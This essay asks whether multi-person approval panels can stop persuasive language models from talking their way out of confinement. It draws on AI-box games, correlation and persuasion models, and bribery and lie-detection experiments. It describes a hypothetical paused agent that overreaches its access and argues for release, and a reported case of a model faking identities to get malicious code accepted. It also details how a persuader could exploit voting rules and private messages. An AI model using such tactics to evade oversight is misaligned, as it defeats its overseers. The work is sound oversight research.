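# Testing whether panels of human approvers can withstand persuasive language models

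## The question, and the AI-box experiments it grew from

Under a multi-approver veto, an action can go ahead only if several people all consent, so any one of them can stop it. Organisations adopt such rules where one person's mistake or bad faith could do a lot of damage. Many banks divide the keys or the combination of a vault between two employees, and some companies require two executives to sign a cheque. Amazon's cloud service offers a looser version, in which a set number of people from a named team must approve before anyone can access a backup vault. Some proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence apply the idea to an AI system that its operators have confined or paused, so that the system may act again only when several people agree. The hope, which an experiment could test, is that a system able to talk one person into a bad decision would have a much harder time persuading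 three.

The best-known rule of this kind applies to nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's two-person concept is meant to prevent any individual from launching one by accident or out of malice. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, a sealed envelope is kept in a safe with two locks, and each of the two officers on duty can open only one of them. The officers compare the code in the envelope with the code in the launch order. They then put their launch keys into slots too far apart for one person to reach both, and turn them together. A crew in a second launch centre has to do the same.

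Such a rule might resist persuasion as well as theft, because people differ in what moves them and a persuader who needs everyone's consent has to convince the most stubborn person. But launch officers compare two codes to check that an order is genuine, and do not judge whether it is wise. The Air Force discharged a major, Harold Hering, for asking how he could know that an order came from a sane president. People who supervise an AI system would instead have to judge reasons.

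### A paused agent and the people it must convince

Suppose a company has an AI agent maintaining its billing software. One night the agent tries to open a customer database that its task does not obviously require, and an automatic alarm pauses it. The agent can still send messages, so it tells the people in charge that it needed the database for a repair, that the alarm misfired, and that thousands of customers will get wrong invoices by morning unless it can resume.

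An approver is a person whose consent the agent needs (called a gatekeeper in the AI-box games described below). A panel is two or more approvers who decide on the same request under a stated voting rule. The agent's message is called a release request, as is a confined system's request to get out or regain its access. The persuader in an experiment is whoever argues for approval, either a language model or, in some comparison arms, a human.

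The alarm may really have misfired. If the company's written rules allow the database access and the agent's story is true, the request is legitimate and the approvers should grant it. If the rules forbid the access, or there was no repair, the request is illegitimate. Approvers can therefore fail by approving an illegitimate request (wrongful release) or by refusing a legitimate one (wrongful refusal). A panel that refuses everything never commits a wrongful release, but it makes the agent of little use to the company.

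A panel may decide by unanimity, where the agent needs every approver's consent, or by majority, where it needs more than half, such as two out of three. Members of a nominal panel decide separately and someone combines their votes afterwards, while members of an interacting panel may talk to one another before the final vote. The company might also rotate approvers so that none of them deals with the same agent for long.

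Each additional keyholder makes theft harder because the thief has another key to steal. The billing agent instead persuades keyholders to turn their keys, and the same argument may work on all of them. If the invoice story convinces the first approver because it sounds urgent and the logs that would refute it are hard to read, the second approver faces the same urgency and the same logs. This is called correlated failure, meaning that the same request fools several approvers together more often than if their errors were independent. Discussion could help if one approver thinks to ask for the repair ticket, but it could hurt if the first one convinced starts arguing the agent's case to the rest.

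AI systems have already tried to persuade people whose approval they needed. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code during a July 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The model submitted the code under one invented identity and endorsed it under another, which gave the maintainer, in effect a lone approver, a fake second opinion. The people involved noticed, and the attempt failed.

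### Yudkowsky's games

The idea of testing approvers by arguing with them is much older than language models. Around 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, kept hearing proposals to build an advanced AI in sealed hardware, let it communicate only by text with its programmers, and keep it there until they were convinced it was safe. He replied that a mind far beyond the human level would simply convince them. When several people told him they could not imagine any words that would make them let the AI out, he offered to play the AI himself.

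In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced two such games to a mailing list that July. Nathan Russell had played the gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky had agreed to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper kept him in, but both gatekeepers let him out.

The two sides had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours' conversation. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game, as a guide for others, and said he had voluntarily followed it in both games. Under it, the person playing the AI may lie and manipulate within the conversation but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily, not if the gatekeeper is tricked into typing the words. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up but may otherwise resist by any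 means, including being illogical, flatly refusing, or dropping out of character.

One rule favours the AI player by letting them decide how any test inside the story turns out. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one, and cannot reply that it killed the patients. The gatekeeper is free not to care, but cannot independently check anything, and is therefore worse off than an approver who can open the billing agent's logs.

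The players may reveal only the outcome unless both consent to share more. When a member of the list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky (2002) refused in a reply headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. He wrote that readers would look at the transcript and decide that they would not have been convinced, and that he wanted to deny them that comfort.

After the first two games, people began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him, and he played three more. He won the third game but lost the fourth and fifth, for a total of three releases in five games. He then stopped, partly because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. The gatekeeper in the third game later explained that he had gone in intending to be indifferent to the money and curious about the methods.

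### Later games by others

Other people also played the game. According to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on LessWrong, the discussion site where most of these reports appear, Justin Corwin ran 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself. He got out in many of the games but not all, and the page gives no exact count.

A LessWrong user called Tuxedage left a fuller record. He lost as the AI in January 2013. That September, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported two wins, one of them as gatekeeper. In the other he played the AI, and a user called SoundLogic released him under amended rules that stopped the gatekeeper from browsing the web or answering every message with a single letter. He then played the two highest bidders, who paid $300 each and would have owed $750 if he had got out. Both refused to release him, one for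 two and a half hours and the other for five. One more win brought his stated record to three wins and three losses. That seems to include his win as gatekeeper and, if so, he won two of his five games as the AI. He was not sure whether skill or luck explained his wins.

Players have also published accounts of single games. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) won as the AI against a gatekeeper who had put the AI's chance of winning at zero, and published the log with his consent, though the players had to reconstruct part of it from memory. In Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), the gatekeeper gave in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. The AI player in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

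Excluding Corwin's, these reports cover fourteen games, and the AI was released in seven. That fifty per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often the AI wins, because a gatekeeper who simply says no for two hours has little to report. Tuxedage thought in 2013 that the AI lost the great majority of games, and a commenter on Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper without writing it up.

### One gatekeeper by rule

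None of these games tested a panel, and Yudkowsky's protocol rules one out by specifying a single gatekeeper, played by one person. The gatekeeper may ask the AI to rebut advice from imaginary friends, but may not consult real friends or make the AI address an imaginary committee. The gatekeeper also can't stall by asking for a week to think, because the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

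These restrictions suit a test of one person's confidence in their own resolve, but they also rule out a sensible approver's first step, which is to wait and consult others. One reader of the frustrated AI player's report said he would often respond to a real boxed AI by sleeping on it and asking some other smart people. SoundLogic's case suggests that this could matter, because after a fair amount of thought he or she no longer stood by the decision to release Tuxedage. A colleague who had not spent the evening in that conversation might have objected at the time.

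The same page lists committees among the variants that future players might try. In one, the AI must convince every member of a committee of gatekeepers (the unanimity rule) or most of them (the majority rule). In another, a single gatekeeper imagines a committee. In a third, every member is physically able to free the AI but has the right to do so only in unison with the others. The AI can talk secretly with any member, who may then report the conversation to the others truthfully or falsely. This committee is weaker than a launch crew, since one persuaded member who ignores the rule can free the AI. Yudkowsky warned that such games would need a lot more time and left them to others.

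Players and readers still argued about committees. One view in the discussion of Tuxedage's games was that no competent organisation would leave the decision to one person, because a group of mutually suspicious people is far harder to convince. Others doubted this, arguing that an AI might promise to spare whichever member freed it, or persuade each member that another was about to give in, and that every extra member adds another set of weaknesses to exploit. Someone rightly asked whether there was any evidence that groups are harder to convince, but the games could not answer that question.

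### Why the games do not settle it

On his protocol page, Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". In another *Re: AI-Box Experiments* message (2002), he wrote that his aim was to show that people who could not imagine being convinced were wrong. One genuine release is enough to show that, but anyone deciding whether to hire a second approver needs to know how often people release the AI and how much a second person changes that rate.

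The AI-box games lacked most features of a controlled experiment. Nobody assigned gatekeepers at random. Yudkowsky accepted people who advocated boxing and said they could not be persuaded, Tuxedage took the highest bidders, and Datawitch played against a housemate. There was also no control condition, such as a two-hour session in which the AI player makes no case for release, so nobody knows how many gatekeepers would have opened the box out of curiosity. Because most transcripts are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a gatekeeper was persuaded by the argument or decided that a loss would be good publicity for AI risk. Tuxedage partly addressed this by letting a third person read the logs of one game and confirm that both players had followed the rules.

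The experiments also lack legitimate requests, which may be the most awkward gap. In pinkgothic's game, the AI player played a friendly AI that wanted to help mankind, and the agreed story left the AI's real character unknown. Nothing in the game settles whether releasing it was a mistake, so the release can't be counted as either wrongful or correct.

A sceptic can go further and doubt that the results apply to real guards at all. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* makes this argument using prisons, where even clever prisoners seldom persuade guards to release them. The point is fair, but a prison guard has a job to lose and colleagues nearby, while most gatekeepers sat alone with a few dollars at stake.

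Finally, the persuader in every one of these games was human. Researchers can now properly study language models as persuaders, and the better experiments supply much of what the games lacked. In the four preregistered experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), software randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared models with people who earned money for persuading quiz-takers, and the models were more persuasive. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 401 people completed a study in which a decision-maker heard from GPT-5 or from another participant. The researchers randomly chose the answer each persuader had to defend, and the human persuaders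 argued against their own first answer 48% of the time.

In all of these studies the persuader faced one person at a time, and nobody had to decide whether to release anything. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested a language model arguing for release or resumption before a panel of human approvers. Levy and colleagues recommend multi-person authorisation for steps such as moving a model's weights. They write that the wider threat of AI persuasion to human control is "not yet systematically studied" and list experiments on people as a next step.

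## How much a second or third approver should help

Without a panel experiment to consult, we can start with a theoretical estimate. Suppose an illegitimate request fools each approver with probability p, independently of the others. Under the unanimity rule, a panel of n approvers wrongly releases the system only if all n are fooled, which has probability pⁿ. An experiment would test this optimistic prediction, and there are several reasons to expect it to fail.

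### If approvers err independently

Suppose, for illustration, that a lone approver grants 40% of the paused billing agent's illegitimate requests and 85% of its legitimate ones. If every approver must agree, two would wrongly release the agent on 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of illegitimate requests, and three would do so on 6.4%.

Adding approvers also blocks more legitimate requests. Two approvers would grant 72% of them and three would grant 61%. Given 100 legitimate requests and 100 that should be refused, one approver wrongly grants 40 and wrongly refuses 15, while a panel of three that must agree unanimously wrongly grants about 6 and wrongly refuses about 39. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to let a misbehaving agent into the customer database than to send out wrong invoices.

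A two-out-of-three majority releases the agent if exactly two approvers agree, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do, so the probability is 3p²(1−p) + p³. The panel would therefore approve 35% of illegitimate requests and 94% of legitimate ones. It mainly reduces wrongful refusals and does little to prevent wrongful releases. Against a stronger persuader it would make wrongful releases more common, because majority voting raises any rate above one half. If a persuader could fool 60% of lone approvers, a two-out-of-three panel would wrongly release it 65% of the time.

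### If the same request fools everyone

Multiplying the approvers' error rates underestimates the risk if their errors are positively correlated. Suppose each approves an illegitimate request with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their decisions on such requests, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always vote alike. The probability that both approve is then p² + ρp(1−p). With p = 0.40 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.16 + 0.12, or 28%, so the second approver prevents 30% of the wrongful releases, compared with 60% under independence. A request that has fooled the first approver then has a 70% chance of fooling the second, rather than 40%.

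Engineers who estimate the risk of human error in places like nuclear plants make a similar correction. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe a standard method that sorts pairs of actions into five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, each with its own equation for the chance of a second error after a first. The usual equation for "high" dependence is (1 + p)/2, the same as with ρ = 0.5. So 0.5 is a pessimistic but not absurd value for two people reading the same message and logs.

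For three approvers the correlation between pairs is not enough, and one needs a model of where it comes from. The beta-binomial model assumes that requests differ in how deceptive they are. Each request has its own probability q of fooling an approver, q varies from request to request around an average of p, and approvers err independently once q is fixed. The spread of q is what produces the correlation. At ρ = 0.5 the spread is wide: many requests fool almost nobody and many others fool almost everybody. The probability that all three approve is then

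p × [p + ρ(1−p)] / 1 × [p(1−ρ) + 2ρ] / (1+ρ),

which is 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 22.4%. The third approver faces only requests that have already fooled two people, and such requests are mostly the very deceptive ones.

| Rule | Illegitimate requests granted, ρ = 0 | Illegitimate requests granted, ρ = 0.5 | Legitimate requests granted, ρ = 0 | Legitimate requests granted, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
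| One approver | 40% | 40% | 85% | 85% |
| Two of two | 16% | 28% | 72% | 79% |
| Three of three | 6.4% | 22.4% | 61% | 75% |
| Two of three | 35% | 39% | 94% | 86% |

Adding more approvers lowers the error rate slowly. At ρ = 0.5, a unanimous panel of five would wrongly release the agent about 17% of the time, slightly more often than two independent approvers. A company in this position would do better to make its second approver less like the first than to hire a third and a fourth. It could, for instance, give the second approver different logs or a different job.

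The 22.4% figure depends on the beta-binomial assumption. If we know only that each approver errs 40% of the time and each pair errs together 28% of the time, all three could err together anywhere from 16% to 28% of the time. An experiment with pairs therefore cannot determine how much a third approver would help.

### How a panel could do worse than one person

Correlation alone cannot push the unanimous approval rate above p. The whole panel approves only when the first approver does, so it cannot approve more often than that approver. At ρ = 1, the other approvers neither help nor do harm. If approvers differ in strictness, the unanimous rate cannot exceed that of the strictest one. These limits apply only to unanimous approval, since a majority can outvote its strictest member.

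An experiment might nevertheless find that a unanimous panel wrongly releases the agent more often than a lone approver. If neither chance nor differences between the two groups of people could explain this, the panel members must be behaving differently from how they would alone.

A second approver may add little protection if the two rely on each other's veto, because an approver who trusts a colleague to read the logs may only skim them. If only the second approver does this and approves whatever the first one approves, the panel's rate is 40%, the same as the first approver's alone. If both do it, the panel can do worse than one approver. If sharing the decision raised each person's rate from 40% to 64%, two otherwise independent approvers would release the agent 41% of the time, and the entire benefit would be gone. With ρ = 0.5, a rise to 53% would be enough.

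A careful approver can also make the wrong decision by reasoning well. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) model juries in which requiring a unanimous verdict may produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. Under unanimity, a juror's vote to convict matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts should therefore infer that, if their vote matters, the evidence looks fairly bad for the defendant, and may vote to convict despite those doubts.

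The billing agent's approvers are in the same position as jurors, except that they vote on release instead of conviction. Suppose half of all requests are legitimate, approvers consider wrongly approving a request as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and each privately gets a good impression from 85% of legitimate requests and 40% of illegitimate ones. An approver with a bad impression should think there is a 20% chance that the request is legitimate. But if all three members of a panel must approve, that approver's vote changes the outcome only when both colleagues approve. If they approved because their own impressions were good, the chance that the request is legitimate rises to 53%, so the third approver should approve it too, despite the bad impression.

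If every doubter did this, approvals would carry no information and the argument would fail. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by voting differently, doubters approve some of the time. Compared with everyone voting on their own impressions, this raises wrongful releases only from 6.4% to 7.9% in a panel of three, where doubters approve about 5% of the time. In a panel of twelve, doubters approve 75% of the time, and wrongful releases rise from almost none to 14%. Past a certain size, adding strategic approvers makes the panel less safe.

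This is probably a small worry for panels of two or three. With these numbers, a doubter on a panel of two should still refuse, and so should a doubter on a panel of three who wants to be 90% sure before releasing anything. Coughlan (*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, 2000) answered that unanimity is defensible again once the model allows for mistrials and lets jurors talk before they vote. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that people in groups of three and six do sometimes vote strategically, although the groups' decisions differed from what the theory predicted.

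If approvers talk to each other, one who has been persuaded may win over the rest. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* has a formula that fits this case, although it is about the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. Dewan assumes that, with probability λ, an outside power controls all the judges, who then vote to convict regardless of the truth. Otherwise, the judges vote independently.

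Now let λ instead be the probability that the persuader's story convinces all three members of a panel during discussion. The panel then wrongly releases the agent with probability (1−λ) × 0.064 + λ, which exceeds the lone approver's 40% once λ is above 36%. Smaller values of λ also make the panel's agreement less informative. When λ is 0, unanimous approval is 9.6 times as likely for a legitimate request as for an illegitimate one. When λ is 20%, it is only 2.8 times as likely, not much better than the 2.1 times for a single approver's yes.

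Dewan argues that when capture is likely enough, a verdict with one dissent is better evidence than a unanimous one, because the dissent shows that the judges were free. His benches had at least 23 members. With three approvers and the billing agent's rates, the agent would have to sweep the whole panel about four times in five before a split vote became better evidence, so a company has little reason to copy the Sanhedrin's rule against unanimous convictions.

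### If the persuader chooses the evidence

So far p has been a fixed number, which assumes the agent sends the same message no matter who will read it. A capable persuader would adapt its message to the panel. Economists have studied this problem using Bayesian persuasion, a framework Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In this framework, the persuader can choose which test to run but cannot lie about the results. The audience knows how the test works, sees the result, and updates its beliefs correctly.

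Suppose half of the agent's requests are legitimate, and an approver releases a request only if at least 80% sure that it is legitimate. The best test for the agent passes every legitimate request and a quarter of the illegitimate ones. Of 200 requests, 100 legitimate and 25 illegitimate ones pass, so the approver can be exactly 80% sure that a request that passes is legitimate. If the approver wants to be 90% sure, the agent has to use a stricter test that passes only a ninth of the illegitimate requests.

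If the two approvers' errors were independent, a panel that required both to approve would release a quarter of a ninth of the illegitimate requests, or 2.8%. But Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, show that when the voters share the same interest in the truth, the persuader does exactly as well as if it faced the strictest voter alone. The panel therefore wrongly releases 11%. The 80% approver adds no protection, because any evidence that satisfies the stricter approver satisfies both.

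On this theory, a second approver helps only if they are stricter than the first. Adding one is still useful when a company can't tell in advance who is strict. If half the staff require 80% certainty and half require 90%, and the agent knows whom it faces, one randomly chosen approver wrongly releases it 18% of the time, a panel of two 15%, and a panel of three 13%. These reductions are much smaller than those for the unanimous panels in the table, even when ρ is 0.5.

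*Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) models a lobbyist who supplies public evidence for a policy to a committee whose members can pay to investigate further before voting. In this model, the best voting rule lets the most demanding member decide alone. No other rule is less likely to pass a bad policy or more likely to pass a good one, and under no other rule do members spend less on investigation. The lobbyist gives the deciding member enough evidence to make further investigation pointless, because otherwise the member would investigate.

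The result assumes that the lobbyist can freely produce any evidence he likes. Akkar gives a counterexample in which the lobbyist has only two possible tests. One committee member wants to be 80% sure a policy is good before approving it, and the other wants to be 60% sure. If the stricter member decides, the committee passes 80% of good policies and blocks 80% of bad ones. If the more lenient member decides, it passes all the good policies but blocks only a third of the bad ones, so neither arrangement is better on both counts. The billing agent is probably closer to the counterexample, because it has only the existing logs and can't order new ones at will. The result also assumes that committee members settle on the pattern of voting and checking that suits the lobbyist best. If each expects the others to investigate, they may all go on investigating.

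Voting rules matter more when approvers care about different things. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters and three equally likely situations. In each situation, a different voter gains 1.1 from a proposal and the other two lose 1 each. Without more information, every voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. A politician who needs two votes can run a test that only rules out one of the three situations. The voter who would have gained in that situation is now sure to lose, but the other two each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they vote yes. The proposal always passes, even though each voter's expected loss before the test is still 0.3. Under unanimity it would never pass, because the three payoffs always add up to a loss, so at least one voter expects to be worse off whatever the test shows.

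Approvers who apply the same written rules would agree if they knew all the facts. Alonso and Câmara show that a politician's persuasion can leave even such voters worse off under majority rule. If the voters also agree on which situations are better than others, none of them prefers majority rule to unanimity, because unanimity makes the politician provide better evidence.

In theory, a persuader who can speak to each approver privately can do better still. Bardhi and Guo find that private messages give it no advantage when approval must be unanimous. Under a majority rule, however, it can get approval almost every time. Suppose it needs two votes of three. In nearly every case, it privately recommends approval to all three, whether or not the request is legitimate, so no single vote changes the outcome. In rare cases, mostly when the request is legitimate, it recommends approval to exactly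 two of them. Each approver realizes that their vote matters only in those rare cases, when the request is probably legitimate, and so approves.

This trick works only on people who reason about when their vote counts. An approver who instead asked how much a recommendation means when it comes nearly every time would ignore it. But private messages also make the persuader's planning easier. According to *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020), a persuader can quickly compute its best private messages for such a vote, whereas even approximating the best public one is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for large electorates. With only three approvers, the persuader could simply try the options, so the difficulty of planning a public message wouldn't protect the panel.

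Bardhi and Guo find that restricting each voter's evidence to that voter's own concern partly remedies the majority case. For example, one approver might see only evidence about the agent's database permissions, and another only evidence about the repair. The persuader can then no longer be certain of approval, and every voter is better off.

In their model, adding a voter to a unanimous panel never helps the persuader. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus Building*, reach a different answer because checking the evidence takes effort. A pessimist deciding alone may refuse without checking because it isn't worth the effort. But if a more open-minded colleague is willing to check, the pessimist may go along with that colleague's approval. The persuader can therefore do better against two people than against one, by first persuading the open-minded member, whose approval then sways the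 pessimist. This is another way a panel can have a higher release rate than a lone approver.

### How well these models fit a chatbot

Most of these models assume that the persuader reports its test results honestly, but a chatbot can invent evidence, such as a repair ticket. Li and Xu's *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* is closer to the chatbot's situation, because its persuader chooses a test publicly, sees the result privately, and can then claim anything. Even with several approvers, the persuader still has to convince only the one least likely to accept.

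But the persuader in Li and Xu's model is also worse off if some projects go ahead, so approvers have some reason to believe it. They have no such reason to believe an agent that wants to resume no matter what. Perfectly rational approvers who knew this would ignore the agent's unsupported claims and consider only what they could check. Human approvers probably won't manage that. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, people changed their answers because of what a model wrote to them, even when the researchers had randomly chosen the answer it had to defend. None of the committee models accounts for urgency, flattery or fluency, which may sway a strict approver as easily as a lenient one.

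The theory fits best when the agent controls which genuine evidence the approvers see. For example, the billing agent might offer to run a diagnostic whose output it cannot alter, but choose one that its request would pass whether or not the request is justified. In such cases, the approvers' strictness should matter more than their number. When the agent relies on rhetoric, the correlation formulas are a better guide, but they require a value of ρ that can only be measured by experiment.

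## What experiments with joint human decisions have found

The closest evidence about ρ comes from economists' and psychologists' studies of joint decisions. The experiments structured most like a panel of approvers are about bribery, where two officials must both agree before a corrupt deal goes ahead.

### Two officials and a bribe

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend this kind of double approval, which they call the four-eyes principle. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested the principle with 192 people who played a bribery game for real money at the University of Munich.

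In each round, a briber could send an official up to 12 units, worth five cents each, and Schikora tripled the amount. The official could reject the bribe and keep only a third of the tripled sum. An official who accepted it could keep the money and do nothing, or pay 4 units to do the briber a favour worth 16. Each favour cost outsiders 24 units, which came from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people interacted for ten rounds.

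In some sessions, two officials decided together, and either could stop the deal. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute, and after that any remaining objection was final.

Lone officials went through with the corrupt deal 25% of the time. If two such officials had decided independently, both would have done so about 6% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each official received as much as a lone official, and 42% when they split the bribe and the cost. These two rates are imprecise because they come from only 16 and 12 pairs, but both are significantly higher than the rate for lone officials.

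The 6% benchmark is somewhat too low. Big bribes tempted officials more than small ones did, so two officials would have agreed more often than chance even without communicating. But this correlation cannot explain why pairs had a higher rate than lone officials, so the officials must have behaved differently in pairs.

In the sessions where each official received a full bribe, both officials' first choice was to do the favour in 24% of cases, about the same rate as for officials deciding alone. In another 32% they disagreed at first. The objector could have blocked the deal by holding firm, but 73% of these deals went ahead. One official had therefore initially opposed about half of the completed deals. About 40% of the officials' first choices favoured the deal, compared with 25% among people deciding alone, though discussions in earlier rounds may have caused some of that difference.

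Schikora also sorted 132 statements from the officials' chats. In more than half, officials argued for managing the briber strategically, usually by doing the favour so that the bribes would keep coming. They mentioned the harm to others in only 12%. When someone raised it, a statement in favour of the deal usually followed, and in most of those conversations the officials ended up doing the favour.

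Pairs seem to have been better than lone officials at profiting from bribes. According to Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of 2 units bought a favour from a lone official 15% of the time and from a pair 9% of the time. A bribe of 8 units bought one from a lone official 56% of the time and from a pair 72% of the time. By refusing small bribes and rewarding large ones more often than lone officials did, the pairs taught the briber to pay more.

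Nobody deceived the officials about what the favour would do, so this is quite different from being talked into a mistake. Stopping the deal was not always honest, since an official could stop it by taking the bribe and doing nothing, which paid better in that round. Some of the lone officials' apparent restraint may have been short-sighted greed, which a colleague would have ended by pointing out the value of future bribes. An approver who gains nothing from a release and may never see the same persuader again has no such deal to protect. The worry applies more directly if the billing agent's approvers both have to stay up all night whenever they refuse it.

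A larger experiment without repeated dealing found no such effect. Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, recruited more than 860 students and finance professionals. Some of them chose how much of 16 strangers' money to take, once alone and once in a pair that could chat and had to agree on a figure. Students took 69% and professionals 64% when deciding alone, and pairs took about as much. This suggests that talking to a partner does not by itself make people greedier. But neither partner could protect the strangers' money with a veto, so a scrupulous partner had less power than an approver would.

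### Whether talking explains the disagreement

Other bribery experiments have had mixed results. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Frank, Li and colleagues (2015) found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether paying or taking bribes. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups. The data, which Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) published as *Converted data*, cover 504 students.

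Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The study is only indirect evidence about joint approval, because its pairs proposed the bad deal rather than deciding whether to approve it.

Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019) found in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* that the four-eyes principle reduced corruption because bribes were less certain to work. But the benefit disappeared when an intermediary knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. A language model that had learned from earlier requests what persuades each approver might have a similar advantage. An experiment that gives the model no information about the approvers could therefore make a panel look safer than it is.

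In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) noticed that players deciding jointly could talk to each other in the experiments by Schikora and by Frank and colleagues, but not in the one by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch. To see whether this explained the differing results, Horten had 177 people at the University of Passau play a simpler game for five rounds, with new partners in each round. A bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it. The officials decided without contact in half of the conditions and could first chat for 30 seconds in the other half.

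Each official accepted bribes about as often with chat (52%) as without it (50%). But chat raised the share of bribes that both officials accepted from 25% to 41%, and the share that both refused from 25% to 38%. In the previous section's terms, p stayed almost the same while ρ rose from about 0 to nearly 0.6. Without chat, adding a second official halved the number of successful bribes, as the independence formula predicts, but half a minute of chat removed most of that protection.

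The officials hardly argued, either. In most messages they just stated their intention or asked for the other person's, and few messages mentioned the harm. So approvers' errors may become correlated even if neither persuades the other, simply because one learns how the other plans to vote.

Horten's experiment was a student seminar project that paid participants in snacks, and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper. An official who accepted alone got nothing, so officials had little reason not to go along with a partner, whereas an approver who thinks a request is dangerous has a reason to hold out. Even when they could chat, pairs approved fewer bribes than a single official, who approved 52%. Talking can therefore explain why a second official might add little protection, but we also need the profits from continued dealing to explain why Schikora's pairs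 did worse than individuals.

### Groups that judge lies

The bribed officials knew that the deal was harmful, but approvers facing a false story about a repair would first have to notice that it is false. In most experiments, people distinguish lies from truths only slightly better than chance.

In *Group discussion improves lie detection*, Klein and Epley (2015) compared how well individuals and groups of three could tell whether people in videos were lying. Some of the lies were trivial, and others came from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which contestants promise to share a prize and may then try to steal it. The news site ScienceAlert reported that groups were about 8% better than individuals with the trivial lies and about 4% better with the game-show lies. According to Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*, groups detected up to 62% of lies, while individuals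 averaged at most 54% in any of the experiments.

Klein and Epley attribute the gain to the discussion itself and not to the pooling of separate opinions. The gain is small, and a group that detects 62% of lies still believes 38% of them. Three people who each detect 54% of lies, vote separately and can each veto would all believe the same lie only about 10% of the time if their errors were independent, but together they would also reject most true statements.

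Other researchers have found smaller gains or none. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, mention two earlier experiments in which pairs or small groups were no better than individuals. They also note that Klein and Epley's groups were better than individuals at spotting lies but not at recognising truths.

In their own experiment, 250 people read 16 written accounts of holidays, half of them invented, and judged whether each was true. Most participants then saw the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 other people and could change their minds. Accuracy across the whole experiment rose from 64.6% to 66.6%, and the number of opinions people saw made no significant difference. A comparison group saw only a short summary of the story before answering again. Their improvement was not quite distinguishable from that of people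 who saw one other opinion, so some of the gain may have come simply from reconsidering.

*Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of a second look. In the study, 111 students rated how believable each of four news stories was, then either wrote down their reasoning alone or discussed the story in threes for six minutes, and then rated it again. On a six-point scale, accuracy on fake stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion, but only from 3.88 to 4.08 after solitary writing, an increase that could be chance. Accuracy on real stories did not improve. The evidence is preliminary because the study used only two fake stories and two real ones, but it agrees with Klein and Epley's. If the result holds for release requests, discussion should prevent some wrongful releases but do little about wrongful refusals.

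An experiment at Stanford University gives a better idea of what a veto would add. There, 124 students working alone and 40 groups of three judged whether social media posts were true or false. The groups had to discuss each post and agree on a verdict. The researchers also simulated groups by combining the answers of students who had worked alone. If we treat calling a post true as approving it, the results look like this:

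| Who decided | False posts approved | True posts approved |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 17.9% | 69.8% |
| Three people who discussed and agreed | 10.5% | 71.0% |
| Three separate votes, majority rule | 9.9% | 77.5% |
| Three separate votes, unanimity rule | about 1% | 34.4% |

The 1% is estimated from the experiment's other figures. Discussion did no better here than a majority of separate votes, which seems to contradict Klein and Epley. The likely reason is that the Stanford students were already good at spotting false posts. A majority vote helps a lot when each voter is right 82% of the time, but it would raise a 54% detection rate only to about 56%.

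The last row is the relevant one for a panel with vetoes. Three students voting separately would have blocked almost every false post, but also two thirds of the true ones. Discussion removed most of both effects, so the group behaved like one slightly more careful person. But the posts could not answer questions or adapt to their readers. Against a persuader that can, the errors of people who vote separately would probably be more correlated, making the 1% figure too optimistic.

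### When discussion helps and when it hurts

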